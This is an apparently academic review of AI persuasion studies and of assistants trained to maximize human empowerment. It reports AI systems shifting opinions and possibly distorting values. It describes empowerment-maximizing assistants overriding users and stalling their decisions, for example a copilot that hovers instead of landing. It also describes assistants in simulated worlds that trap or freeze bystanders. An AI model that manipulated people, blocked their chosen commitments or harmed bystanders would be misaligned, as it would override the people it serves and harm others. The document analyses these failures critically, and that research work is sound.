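Recent experiments suggest that influence by conversation is already substantial. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people argued for positions on ten British policy issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, although the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared in advance. Among people who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

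Somebody who decides whether an AI system talks to one of those opponents has at most about 0.31 bits of influence over whether that person ends up in support. The figure is lower if some opponents would have changed sides anyway. Someone who could make this decision separately for a million such people would have up to about 310,000 bits of influence over their opinions, but at most 1 bit over which side wins a referendum.

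The effect on behaviour was also large in a separate experiment, where participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with an AI system raised donations by 21 pence compared with an unrelated conversation, and professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence.

Among participants whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again after five to ten months, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A score with a horizon of ten months would therefore show much less influence over opinions than one that ended with the conversation. However, a person may vote or sign a contract in the meantime, and that decision stands after the opinion has faded, so the horizon and sensor should include such decisions.

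These participants had agreed to talk to a stranger for a study. *Who's in Charge?* instead examines ordinary use, in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. One harm it looks for is distorted value judgments. In its example, someone who cares about a forest comes under pressure, without noticing, to believe that economic needs should come first. This person may know all the facts and still be free to vote either way, so their empowerment hasn't changed.

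Fewer than one conversation in a thousand showed severe potential for each of the three harms in the study. The most common was distortion of beliefs about reality, not of values. These figures measure the potential for harm, because the researchers could seldom see what people did or valued afterwards. The figures may therefore overstate how often people's values actually changed, and they may also miss gradual changes over many conversations, since the study looked at one conversation at a time.

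### Judging a change of mind

One repair is to include wants in the model's state. A's empowerment then includes its influence over what B wants, even if B has not yet acted or never gets a chance to act. B's empowerment can also include control over its own wants. Suppose B can either listen to A or leave the room, and B's wants change only if it listens. B then has 1 bit of influence over its own future wants. If A's messages reach B wherever it goes, that influence falls to zero bits.

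This version is better at detecting attempts to shape people's wants, but it makes a poor goal for an assistant. If B is easily talked into new desires, B can change B's own wants by choosing whom to listen to, and the extra possible wants raise B's score above that of someone with firm convictions. An evaluator also has to infer wants from what people say and do, which empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary. Even with perfect data, manipulation and honest advice count the same if they change B's mind equally reliably.

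Another fix is to judge the result by what B wanted before A spoke. Oberman measures loss by the utility function a person has at the start. His model keeps that function fixed, but we can use the same standard when wants change. B originally wanted position 3. After either of A's messages, B chooses position 1 or 2, so B's success rate falls from 100% to zero by its original wants. By its new wants, the rate is 90%. B's score stays at 2 bits, so it doesn't reflect the drop.

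But people also change their minds for good reasons. Suppose A truthfully tells B that position 3 is overheating the wiring, and B chooses position 2 instead. If we record B's earlier goal as "position 3", A's warning counts as a complete loss of power, but if we record it as "a warm, safe room", the warning helped B. So it is better to describe earlier goals in terms of what people ultimately care about. *Who's in Charge?* takes this approach by defining values as principles that guide a person across many situations. It doesn't count every change in behaviour, or every decision to defer to someone else, as disempowerment.

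Some changes go deeper and alter a person's values. Someone who has never given animals much thought may come to care about them after a long conversation, and later be glad of it. Judged by their earlier values, they lose something each time they turn down meat. Always using people's earlier values would make education look like a loss of power, but if we always used their latest values, an AI system could change those values until people approved of whatever it did. Friends and advertisers influence people too, so we could also compare people's values with those they would have developed without the AI system, but these are hard to know over several years.

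Asking people whether they changed their minds for good reasons is of limited use. Some users in *Who's in Charge?* regretted sending messages that the assistant had written for them, and felt that the words weren't their own. Such regret is useful evidence of harm, but its absence is little evidence that no harm occurred. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. In the persuasion experiments, people felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones, and their suspicion that the persuader had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

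Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. When they limited the AI system to messages of human length and speed, it lost its advantage over debaters who had practised against it. Much of its influence therefore seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. The information could help people decide better if it is accurate and they have time to consider it, but the amount could also overwhelm them.

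An evaluator can test the quality of the influence by changing the message. Suppose B chooses position 1 in 90% of trials after hearing A's full message, in 20% after hearing it without its false claims, and never after silence. Most of A's influence then depends on the false claims. The evaluator can also give B an hour to think, or let someone argue for the other side. If B keeps the new view after both, we have more reason to accept it as B's own. However, a view based on a one-sided selection of true facts may survive an hour of thought, and a badly informed opponent may be too easy to resist.

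## Building an assistant that raises human empowerment

An assistant could help people by increasing what they are able to do, instead of working toward their particular goals. It would estimate how its actions affect the human's empowerment and prefer those that raise it. Researchers have tried this with simulated robots, a landing game, a simulated kitchen and a code editor. As the tasks have become more realistic, the scores they use to measure empowerment have generally become less like channel capacity.

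### Helping without knowing the goal

Suppose heavy objects block a hallway, and someone wants to reach one of the rooms beyond them. A robot could carry the person there, but it would need to know which room. If it cleared the hallway instead, the person could walk to whichever room they wanted. *AvE* uses a similar example to argue that a robot can be useful without knowing the goal or taking over the task.

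The usual alternative is to infer the person's goal. In inverse reinforcement learning, a robot treats a person's behaviour as evidence about the reward they are pursuing, then acts to increase that reward. An assistance game formalizes this by having the human and the robot share a reward function that only the human knows.

*AvE* compares inferring a person's goal with raising their empowerment, using the example of a robot that controls several doors. The person wants to go through door C, but the robot that infers goals wrongly picks door B and opens only that one. A robot that raises the person's empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves door A shut because the person doesn't fit through it, and door D because it leads to the same place as C.

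This comparison is a little unfair to goal inference, because the robot acts only on its best guess. A robot that thought B was 70% likely and C 30% likely would also open both doors if opening the second took no extra effort. The case for empowerment is stronger when the true goal isn't on the robot's list, since no amount of evidence can then lead the robot to it. The case is weaker when the robot can open only one door, because either door gives the person one new place to go and so the same empowerment. Even a rough guess about the goal would then be better than choosing at random.

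Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, add an argument from the premise that power is useful for most goals. If this holds for people, a helper can support common subgoals, such as acquiring resources and staying intact, without knowing what the person ultimately wants. Franzmeyer and colleagues accept that this isn't guaranteed to help in the worst case.

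### A substitute for Asimov's laws

In the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's stories, three laws require robots to protect humans, obey them and preserve themselves, in that order of priority. Robots can't easily apply such laws, because even people disagree about what counts as harm. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, therefore proposed that a robot should maximize a combination of three channel capacities:

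- the human's empowerment, in place of the duty to protect;
- the human's transfer empowerment over the robot, in place of the duty to obey;
- the robot's own empowerment, in place of self-preservation.

Each score was computed for different robot positions on a simulated floor. In one case, a laser beam blocks the human's way but can't hurt the robot. The human's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because the human can then walk past. It is low when the robot stands next to the human and gets in the way. The robot has a reason to block the beam only if the human is near enough to cross it within the horizon.

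Transfer empowerment is meant to keep the robot where the human can influence it. If the robot shuts down whenever the human comes within a set distance, the human can stop it by stepping closer, so transfer empowerment is higher in a ring around that distance. If the robot instead copies the movements of any human it can see, transfer empowerment is high wherever the human is in view. As long as the robot responds consistently, the human can learn to direct it.

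The three scores can conflict. For example, the robot's own empowerment starts to fall in the same ring where the human gains control over it. A strict order of priority would not work well, because a tiny gain in human empowerment is nearly always available, so the robot would never get to the other two. Salge and Polani suggest a weighted sum, which Guckelsberger and Salge had used for a companion in a dungeon game. When enemies threatened both characters, the companion saved itself first, let the player take minor damage, and then killed the player's attacker.

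Salge and Polani think this order may be in the player's interest, since a surviving companion can help later. They conjecture, but didn't test, that a robot maximizing only human empowerment over a long enough horizon would also learn to obey and to preserve itself. Their results are maps of scores, with no baseline and no measure of whether the human achieved anything. The results show only that the idea gives sensible preferences in a few small scenes.

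### Moving blocks and landing a spacecraft

Three years later, *AvE* tested an assistant on real people. Its robot learns from the reward

$$R(s_a, s_h) = R_{\text{original}}(s_a, s_h) + c\,\mathfrak{E}_{\text{human}}(s_h),$$

where the first term covers general requirements, such as avoiding collisions, and $c$ sets the weight on the human's empowerment.

In the first experiment, blocks on a grid trapped a simulated human trying to reach a goal. The robot could move the blocks but couldn't see the goal. One version of the robot estimated empowerment from the number of different end states in 1,000 sampled runs. Another used the variance of the end states, which takes less computation but has the biases of any diversity measure. The baseline inferred the goal from the human's movements. The table gives success rates and the average number of steps in successful trials.

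| Robot | Human trapped in a corner | Human trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, true goal is one of two candidates | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| Goal inference, true goal missing from the candidates | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
| Goal inference, every cell is a candidate | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Number of end states | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |
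| Variance of end states | 99%, 8.79 steps | 100%, 6.71 steps |

Goal inference was best when the robot had a short and correct list of goals. Otherwise, the robot sometimes put a block on the true goal. The human then waited next to the block, and the robot learned nothing more. A better inference method might infer from the waiting that the goal was under the block, so this failure doesn't count against goal inference in general. But the robot that raised empowerment avoided the failure without any model of how people pursue goals.

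The second experiment used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. A copilot program sees the player's last 20 commands and can override them. It receives a reward for landing between the flags but can't see where they are. For the empowerment bonus, the researchers ran ten random continuations from each state and computed the variance of the lander's final positions.

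With simulated pilots, the bonus helped most when the pilot gave a wrong command 30% of the time. The success rate was 11.6% without a copilot, 8.5% with an ordinary copilot and 30.7% with the bonus. The bonus made little difference for a pilot that tended to repeat its last command, whose success rate was 38.4% without the bonus and 37.3% with it.

Twenty people then played 50 rounds with each copilot. They landed successfully in 17% of rounds with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the one that received the bonus, a highly significant difference. The copilot with the bonus mostly slowed and steadied the craft, and participants agreed more strongly that it made parts of the task easier. They also rated their control higher with it, at 4.7 out of 7 compared with 3.6, but this difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions.

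The bonus uses random continuations to measure how varied the craft's movements could be. It doesn't measure how much control the person has, because the copilot steers the same craft. The bonus's weight also has to be chosen carefully. The researchers used 0.001, and at much higher weights the copilot tended to override the player and hover.

### Preserving another agent's choices

The method in *AvE* needs a simulator to try out actions, which a robot in someone's home may not have. Franzmeyer and colleagues wanted a helper that could learn just by watching. Their helper tries to increase the choice of another agent, the leader, using one of three scores:

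- discrete choice, the number of states the leader could be in after $n$ steps;
- entropic choice, the uncertainty in bits about which of those states the leader will be in;
- immediate choice, the uncertainty about the leader's next action.

Of the three scores, immediate choice takes the least computation, but it assumes that every action leads to a different state. All three are based on the leader's own behaviour, so the helper doesn't have to work out what else the leader could have done.

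The helper must not be rewarded for variety that comes from its own movements. If it tosses a coin to decide whether to step left or right, it adds 1 bit of variety to the shared state, but the leader gains nothing. Franzmeyer and colleagues exclude this added variety by measuring only the uncertainty that remains once we know what the helper did.

In one of Franzmeyer and colleagues' test worlds, the leader wants an apple behind a door that stays open only while the helper stands on a switch. Only the leader can collect the apple, and the helper doesn't know that it is the goal. A helper that increases the leader's choice still has a reason to hold the door open, because the leader can then reach more cells. The researchers tested such helpers in three kinds of simulated environment, with computer programs as the leaders. They report that the helpers did much better than other methods that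 use no reward, and about as well as helpers trained on the leader's actual reward, sometimes better.

Using the leader's own behaviour makes the score easy to learn, but lowers it when the leader has clear preferences. Suppose a leader can go left to an apple or right to an empty corner, and goes left 90% of the time. Its immediate choice is 0.47 bits. If the helper takes the apple away and the leader starts choosing at random, its immediate choice rises to 1 bit. The leader's empowerment over where it goes is 1 bit in both cases, because it could always go either way.

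### Contrastive successor representations

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* returns to mutual information but keeps the human's own behaviour. Its objective is effective empowerment, added up over time:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, I(A^H_t;\, S_+ \mid S_t)\right].$$

Here $\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$ are the policies of the human and the robot, $A^H_t$ is the human's action at time $t$, and $S_+$ is a state some random number of steps later. Because the robot maximizes the whole sum, it has a reason to create situations in which the human will have more influence. In one test, a version that considered only the next step did far worse.

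The robot estimates this with successor representations, which summarize the states likely to follow the present one. It learns them by contrast, much as EELMA does for text:

1. The human and the robot act together, and the robot records what happens.
2. One neural network, $\phi$, turns the present state and both agents' actions into a list of numbers. A second, $\phi'$, does the same without the human's action. A third, $\psi$, turns a later state into a list of the same length.
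3. Training makes the lists match closely when the present and later states come from the same run, and poorly when they come from different runs. The measure of the match is the inner product, the sum of the products of corresponding numbers.
4. The robot's reward is how much better the match is when the networks know the human's action, $(\phi - \phi') \cdot \psi$.

With perfectly trained networks, this reward equals

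$$\log \frac{p(s_+ \mid s, a_R, a_H)}{p(s_+ \mid s, a_R)}$$

plus a constant. Suppose the human ends up in the next room 80% of the time after stepping towards the door, but only 40% of the time on average over all their actions. When the human steps towards the door and ends up in the next room, the ratio is 2, which is 1 bit. If the robot blocks the door, the step no longer makes any difference and the logarithm is zero. The unknown constant doesn't matter for choosing actions as long as episodes have a fixed length, but it means that we can't read the reward as an exact number of bits.

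The first test used the grid with blocks from *AvE*. With two blocks, the new method did about as well as the variance-based method from *AvE* but learned more slowly. With five, seven and ten blocks, it earned much higher rewards than the variance-based method, which did worse than a robot that moved at random.

The second test used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. The robot received an image of the kitchen as input, and a program that imitated recorded play took the human's place.

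| Kitchen | Contrastive method | Reward inference | *AvE* | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The contrastive method scored 21% to 40% more than random actions, a useful gain, but the simulated cook evidently did much of the work alone. In the Cramped Room, the reward-inference baseline scored well below random actions, so beating it is weak evidence against inferring rewards in general.

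In one recorded episode, the robot waited for the simulated human to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, although a different pot was nearly full. By following the human's lead, it made the human's choice of pot matter more. A cook who just wanted to finish the meal might have preferred help with the nearly full pot.

### Completing only the predictable code

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies effective empowerment to coding assistants, which are language models that suggest code while a programmer types. A programmer who accepts a long suggestion may then have to fix a wrong assumption in the middle of it. The paper's method, Empower, trains the assistant to write the obvious part and stop before the next real decision.

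A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Let $\ell_{1:n}$ be the first $n$ tokens of a finished program. Empower looks at what the programmer wrote next and finds the longest stretch that a language model $\hat\pi$ would have considered likely enough:

$$i^* = \max\left\{\, i : -\log_2 \hat\pi(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta \,\right\}.$$

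The left side of the inequality is the total surprise of the next $i$ tokens, in bits. It must be below the threshold $\eta$, so the tokens together must have a probability above $2^{-\eta}$.

Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.97, 0.95, 0.93 and 0.4. The total surprise is 0.04 bits after one token, 0.12 after two, 0.22 after three and 1.54 after four. With $\eta = 0.32$, the stretch ends after three tokens. The assistant then trains to produce those three tokens when it sees the code before them. Ellis and colleagues repeat this for thousands of programs, so the assistant learns where to stop without anyone rating its suggestions.

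The model that computes the probabilities receives only the code so far, not the problem the code should solve. Anything that depends on the problem is therefore more likely to get a low probability and end the stretch.

The link to empowerment is an upper bound. Effective empowerment for a single token is the mutual information between the programmer's next token, $\ell^H_{n+1}$, and the later state of the program, $\ell^+$. It can't exceed the uncertainty about the token:

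$$I(\ell^H_{n+1};\, \ell^+ \mid \ell_{1:n}) = H(\ell^H_{n+1} \mid \ell_{1:n}) - H(\ell^H_{n+1} \mid \ell^+, \ell_{1:n}) \le H(\ell^H_{n+1} \mid \ell_{1:n}).$$

If the next token is easy to predict, the programmer has little influence by typing it, and the assistant may as well type it instead. Ellis and colleagues estimate the uncertainty roughly, using only the token the programmer actually wrote. For example, if one token has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, the uncertainty is only 0.08 bits. But if the programmer wrote the rare token, the estimate would be 6.6 bits, and the stretch of predictable tokens would end there.

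The threshold also applies to the total for a stretch rather than to each token. At $\eta = 4$, a stretch can contain 275 tokens with a probability of 99% each, or three fifty-fifty choices, and stay under the limit. An assistant trained at this setting can therefore make some real choices for the programmer.

### Tests with simulated programmers

Ellis and colleagues trained three assistants on solutions to 4,138 competitive programming problems. The method is meant for human-written text, but a language model wrote these solutions, and some may have been wrong. They tested the assistants on 554 problems from LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated benchmark. A larger language model simulated the programmer. In each of up to 50 rounds, it accepted or rejected the assistant's suggestion and then wrote up to ten tokens. Only the simulated programmer saw the problem.

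The table shows how often the finished program passed every test, with $\eta = 0.32$. The standard errors are between 1 and 2 percentage points.

| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Empower | Best other version of the same assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
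| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower came first in every row, although its lead for Qwen3 8B with the Llama programmer could be due to chance. The other versions included untrained assistants and assistants trained on stretches of fixed length. With the Llama programmer, assistants trained on stretches of random length passed only 11% to 16% of the problems. This suggests that the stopping point matters, not just the extra training.

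Ellis and colleagues also report a discounted pass rate, which multiplies each correct solution by

$$0.999^{\,0.1 \times \text{tokens read} + 0.5 \times \text{tokens written}}.$$

A correct program counts as 0.74 if the programmer had to read 1,000 tokens and write 400. Empower also scored highest on this measure in all six rows. With the Llama programmer, untrained assistants limited to ten tokens had a higher acceptance rate than Empower but solved fewer problems.

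The abstract of the 2025 paper *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* gives an average improvement of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline. But the paper's tables give averages of roughly 90% to 120%, and only one pairing of programmer and assistant comes close to 192%. The abstract of the version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, which has the same title, omits the figure.

A more serious gap is that the simulated programmers never worked without an assistant. They were larger models than their assistants and might have solved as many problems alone. The results are good evidence that Empower is better than the other assistants, but they don't show that it is better than having no assistant.

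### The study with 18 people

Eighteen people then tried two assistants based on Llama 3.1 8B. Each person worked on one of two Python problems for 25 minutes without help, then for 15 minutes with each assistant in random order. One assistant used Empower with $\eta = 4$, and the other was the untrained model, limited to 20 tokens. Ellis and colleagues picked these two because people in a pilot study had tended to prefer them.

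| | Empower | Untrained, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Gave more relevant suggestions | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The main result is that 14 of the 18 people would rather use Empower. If people had no preference, at least 14 would choose it about 1.5% of the time, which is the reported p-value of 0.015. Also counting equally strong preferences for the other assistant would double this to 0.03. With so few people, the true share who prefer Empower could be from about 52% to 94%. The difference in relevance was not statistically significant.

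The acceptance rate was 1.9 percentage points higher, a relative increase of 31%. The reported p-value of 0.0002 is close to what we get by treating the roughly 9,700 suggestions as independent. But only 18 people received them, and these people probably differ in how readily they accept suggestions, so the evidence may be weaker than the p-value indicates.

People also accepted fewer suggestions from Empower, about 17 each compared with 21 from the other assistant, and those suggestions were probably shorter. They deleted fewer characters per accepted suggestion with Empower, but if accepted suggestions were of average length, they deleted a larger share of the accepted text, about 22% compared with 16%. The study therefore suggests that people liked an assistant that interrupted them less. It doesn't show whether they liked where the assistant stopped or just its shorter suggestions. A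 comparison with an assistant that wrote equally short suggestions but stopped at random points could separate these two explanations.

### How far these scores are from channel capacity

Channel capacity depends on the actions a person could take, but most of these methods use the actions that the person, or a model of the person, actually takes.

| Design | Score the assistant raises | Human action probabilities behind it | Largest test |
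|---|---|---|---|
| Salge and Polani | Three capacities combined | The best possible ones | Small simulated scenes |
| *AvE* | Number or variance of end states | Random actions | 20 people playing Lunar Lander |
| Franzmeyer and colleagues | Variety of states or actions | The leader's own | Three kinds of simulated environment |
| *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* | Effective empowerment | The human's own | Overcooked with a simulated cook |
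| Ellis and colleagues | Predictability of the text that the assistant completes | A language model's estimate | 18 people writing code |

Capacity is still practical for small systems, such as the linked pendulums of Shah and colleagues, but it would be useless for code. In the model that Ellis and colleagues use, nobody deletes anything, so every later version of the program contains the token that the programmer has just written. The programmer's empowerment for that token is therefore the logarithm of the number of possible tokens at every point in the program. With 100,000 possible tokens, it is 16.6 bits both in the middle of a routine line and at a major design decision. This is another case of the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", and it gives the assistant no reason to stop in one place rather than another.

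Effective empowerment does vary from place to place. But because the later text always reveals the token, the upper bound above becomes an equality, and effective empowerment is exactly the uncertainty about what the programmer will type next. This is the same quantity as Franzmeyer and colleagues' immediate choice. It assigns 1 bit to an arbitrary choice between two variable names, the same as to an even choice between two algorithms. A sensor that registered only what the finished program does would not be affected by the names, but the score would be much harder to compute.

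The link to empowerment is therefore weak, but the assistant may still give people more control. We can test this by giving people goals that the assistant can't see and checking how often they achieve them. Lunar Lander is a test of this kind, because the flags are in a random place and only the player knows where. The rise from 17% to 33% is better evidence of increased control than the preferences of the 18 programmers. The simulated coding test also hides the problem from the assistant, but it involves no real people.

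A similar study with real programmers could randomly assign each person one of eight versions of a program to write. Suppose 90% of people finish their assigned version with one assistant and 60% with another, and each finished program matches exactly one version. The lower bound on goal revelation from interaction logs is then 2.25 bits for the first assistant and 0.91 bits for the second.

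## What goes wrong when an assistant maximizes empowerment

The copilot in Lunar Lander earned a reward for landing as well as for empowerment, and the coding assistant could only add text to a program. These limits made serious mistakes unlikely. An assistant with more freedom to act and empowerment as its main objective might stop people from using the options it gave them. It might also ignore their comfort, or help them in ways that harm someone else.

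### Choices that use up options

Suppose someone can rent any of four flats, and signing a lease rules out the other three for a year. Signing reduces their empowerment over where they will live from 2 bits to 0. An assistant that maximizes their empowerment therefore has a reason to keep them from signing, whichever flat they prefer, and that reason is just as strong the next day.

The copilot in *AvE* had the same problem when the weight on empowerment was too high. It hovered instead of landing, because a craft in the air can still come down in many places and landing rules out the others. An evaluator can detect this failure by checking whether the person finishes fewer of the things they start while their empowerment stays high. The empowerment score alone won't reveal it, because the score is highest while the assistant is stalling.

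*AvE* dealt with the problem by giving empowerment a small weight, but the right weight depends on how long the task lasts. Suppose landing earns 100 points, and a craft in the air has 2 bits more empowerment at each step than one on the ground. With 50 steps left, hovering collects 100 extra bits, so a copilot that maximizes the total will land only if a bit is worth less than one point. With 500 steps left, a bit has to be worth less than a tenth of a point. The method also needs a reward for finishing. Outside a game, somebody has to know what counts as finishing.

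Supporters of empowerment reply that hovering results from short horizons. A real craft has limited fuel, so a pilot who hovers for too long will crash, while one who lands safely has years of further choices ahead. This reply works well for many ordinary commitments. A four-year degree rules out other uses of those years, but it usually opens up more options afterwards.

Other choices remove more options than they create, however far ahead we look. The clearest case is a dying patient who refuses further treatment. Supporters answer that a wish to die usually comes from suffering, and that the person would choose relief over death if relief were available. That is a good reason for an assistant to offer relief first. But an assistant that maximized empowerment would oppose the refusal even if no relief existed, because a person's empowerment is zero after death.

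Another repair is to count what people can actually bring about. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, a goal adds to someone's individual power only if they have some chance of attaining it. A robot that never carried out any order would therefore leave people with little power. The paper works this out for a robot that can do A or B when a person tells it to. The person gives the wrong answer with probability $\varepsilon$ each time. Before the person speaks, the robot promises to act after $k$ matching answers in a row, meaning one order and $k-1$ confirmations. If the answers don't match, the person starts again. The person's capability for either goal is then

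$$C_k = \frac{\gamma^k (1-\varepsilon)^k}{1 - \gamma^k\left[1 - (1-\varepsilon)^k - \varepsilon^k\right]},$$

where $\gamma$ discounts success by a fixed factor for each answer the person has to give. The square bracket is the probability that the answers don't match. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the results are:

| Chance of a wrong answer | Robot obeys at once | One confirmation | Two confirmations |
|---|---|---|---|
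| 0.5% | 0.985 | 0.980 | 0.970 |
| 10% | 0.891 | 0.964 | 0.958 |
| 30% | 0.693 | 0.816 | 0.856 |
| 50% | 0.495 | 0.480 | 0.445 |

At a 10% error rate, the robot should ask for confirmation once and then obey. It asks more often as mistakes become more common, but at 50% the answers are random and asking again only wastes time. A robot that maximized channel capacity would have no reason to ask, because capacity doesn't depend on mistakes in choosing.

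This result depends on the robot's promise. With one confirmation, a person whose order is still open has about 0.9 bits of individual power at $\zeta = 2$, because they can still get either A or B. Once the robot has carried out the order, they have 0 bits. A robot free to decide again at every step would have a reason to put the order off once more, as long as it expected to obey later. So individual power reduces the commitment problem, but the robot also has to bind itself in advance.

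### Enjoyment and relief from suffering

Suppose two medical treatments restore the same abilities in the same time, but one of them hurts. The patient's empowerment is the same with either, so an assistant that maximizes it has no reason to prefer the painless one. If a painkiller makes the patient drowsy and so less able to act, the assistant even has a reason to withhold it. One warning sign is that people's options increase while they report feeling worse.

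In online debates about AI alignment, some supporters of human empowerment have argued that an AI system would need to aim for almost nothing else. Like Franzmeyer and colleagues, they start from the idea that power is useful for most goals. They add that evolution gave people many of their desires, including curiosity, status-seeking and much of what we call fun, because those desires led to more options. They also think that an AI system capable of seeking power for itself would already have most of what it needs to seek power for people.

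Critics reply that this confuses why people have a desire with what they desire. Children play long before they could know that play is useful, and adults would still want to enjoy themselves if enjoyment led to nothing else. An assistant that maximizes options will look for whatever gives people the most, and there is little reason to expect this to be friendship or music, even though these may well give people more options than loneliness and silence do. The assistant could also reduce the conflict between its goal and what people want by persuading them to want power for its own sake, which would not lower their measured empowerment.

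Supporters mainly answer, again, by looking further ahead. They argue that as people give more weight to the distant future, the best plans for different goals become more alike, and empowerment becomes a better guide to all of them. This is plausible for the early part of a plan. Suppose someone's savings double every ten years, and they care only about how much they can spend on enjoyment at some point in the next forty. Their best plan is to save until the end and then spend sixteen times the original sum. An assistant that always tries to preserve their future options will agree with this plan for forty years and then advise them not to spend the money. A longer horizon lengthens the period of agreement, but the person's enjoyment still comes entirely from the spending that the assistant advises against.

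Supporters concede that an assistant aiming only at empowerment would always put long-term options ahead of, for example, an expensive dinner. They suggest that the assistant learn people's short-term wants directly, since these are probably easier to learn, and use empowerment only for the long term. This seems sensible, but the assistant must then again infer what people want, and somebody has to decide where the short term ends. Supporters also accept that one person's empowerment leaves out that person's concern for others, and that nobody yet knows quite how to combine the empowerment of many people.

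Individual power accounts for suffering only slightly better. Freedom from pain can be one of the goals on the list, but if it is one of a thousand equally attainable goals, losing it lowers a person's power by only $\log_2(1000/999)$, or 0.0014 bits. A stronger defence is that people who have the power to relieve their own pain will generally use it. This defence works for most adults as long as the assistant doesn't get in their way, but not for infants or people who are unconscious, who depend on others to act for them.

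Both sides rely on arguments here, not experiments. The tests in the previous section did not make anyone choose between comfort and options.

### What happens to bystanders

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) built a set of small simulated worlds, called Disempower-Grid, to test whether helping one person can disempower another. A user, a bystander and an assistant share a 5 by 5 grid with walls and boxes. The user and the bystander each follow a planned route to a goal cell, earn a point when they reach it and then get a new goal. The assistant can move boxes. One version of the assistant learned to maximize the user's effective empowerment without seeing anyone's goal, and another learned to infer the user's goal and help with it.

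Yang and colleagues define the bystander's disempowerment as a loss relative to a reference assistant, which in the experiments acts at random:

$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A), \qquad J_B(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, E_B(S_t)\right].$$

Here $E_B(S_t)$ is the bystander's effective empowerment at step $t$, $\pi_A$ is the trained assistant's policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy. If $D_B$ is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. To score a state, Yang and colleagues simulate each action the bystander could take next and let everyone move at random for the rest of a three-step horizon. They then compute how much information the bystander's final position gives about that first action.

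For each of four sets of abilities, the table gives the share of 100 generated layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box on the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

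The rate was 27% to 56% for the empowerment-maximizing assistant and 49% to 96% for the goal-inferring one. The difference was significant only when the assistant could move any box. This suggests that the problem comes from serving one person in a shared space, and that maximizing empowerment was, if anything, the less harmful way to do it.

The assistants obstructed the bystander in several ways. One that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. Another arranged boxes into a narrow passage and stood in it. A third left a bystander trapped behind a box in a corner, because moving the box would not have helped the user. When the assistant could freeze the bystander, it did so repeatedly as the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise and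 freezes the bystander to remove that noise. The empowerment calculation already assumes that the bystander moves at random, so an assistant that maximizes empowerment may have less reason to freeze it.

They also prove a condition under which disempowerment must occur. Call an action a trade-off if it raises the user's future empowerment and lowers the bystander's. If the assistant makes ten more trade-offs than the reference assistant would, and each lowers the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.2 bits, the bystander loses empowerment overall unless the assistant's other effects raise it by at least 2 bits. The theorem does little more than add up gains and losses. It identifies what to count, but it doesn't predict how often an assistant will make such trade-offs.

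The percentages in the table are hard to interpret because the paper counts any loss, however small, as disempowerment. An assistant with no overall effect on bystanders could therefore produce a rate near 50%. A rate of 27% would mean that most bystanders did at least as well as with the random assistant, while a rate of 96% is much stronger evidence of harm.

Whether a bystander counts as disempowered also depends on the reference assistant. A random assistant moves boxes and sometimes frees a trapped bystander by accident. Compared with this reference, the bystander in the corner counts as disempowered, even though they would have been just as trapped with no assistant. Every layout also starts the user in a confined spot with boxes alongside, so we can't infer from the rates how common the problem would be in ordinary rooms.

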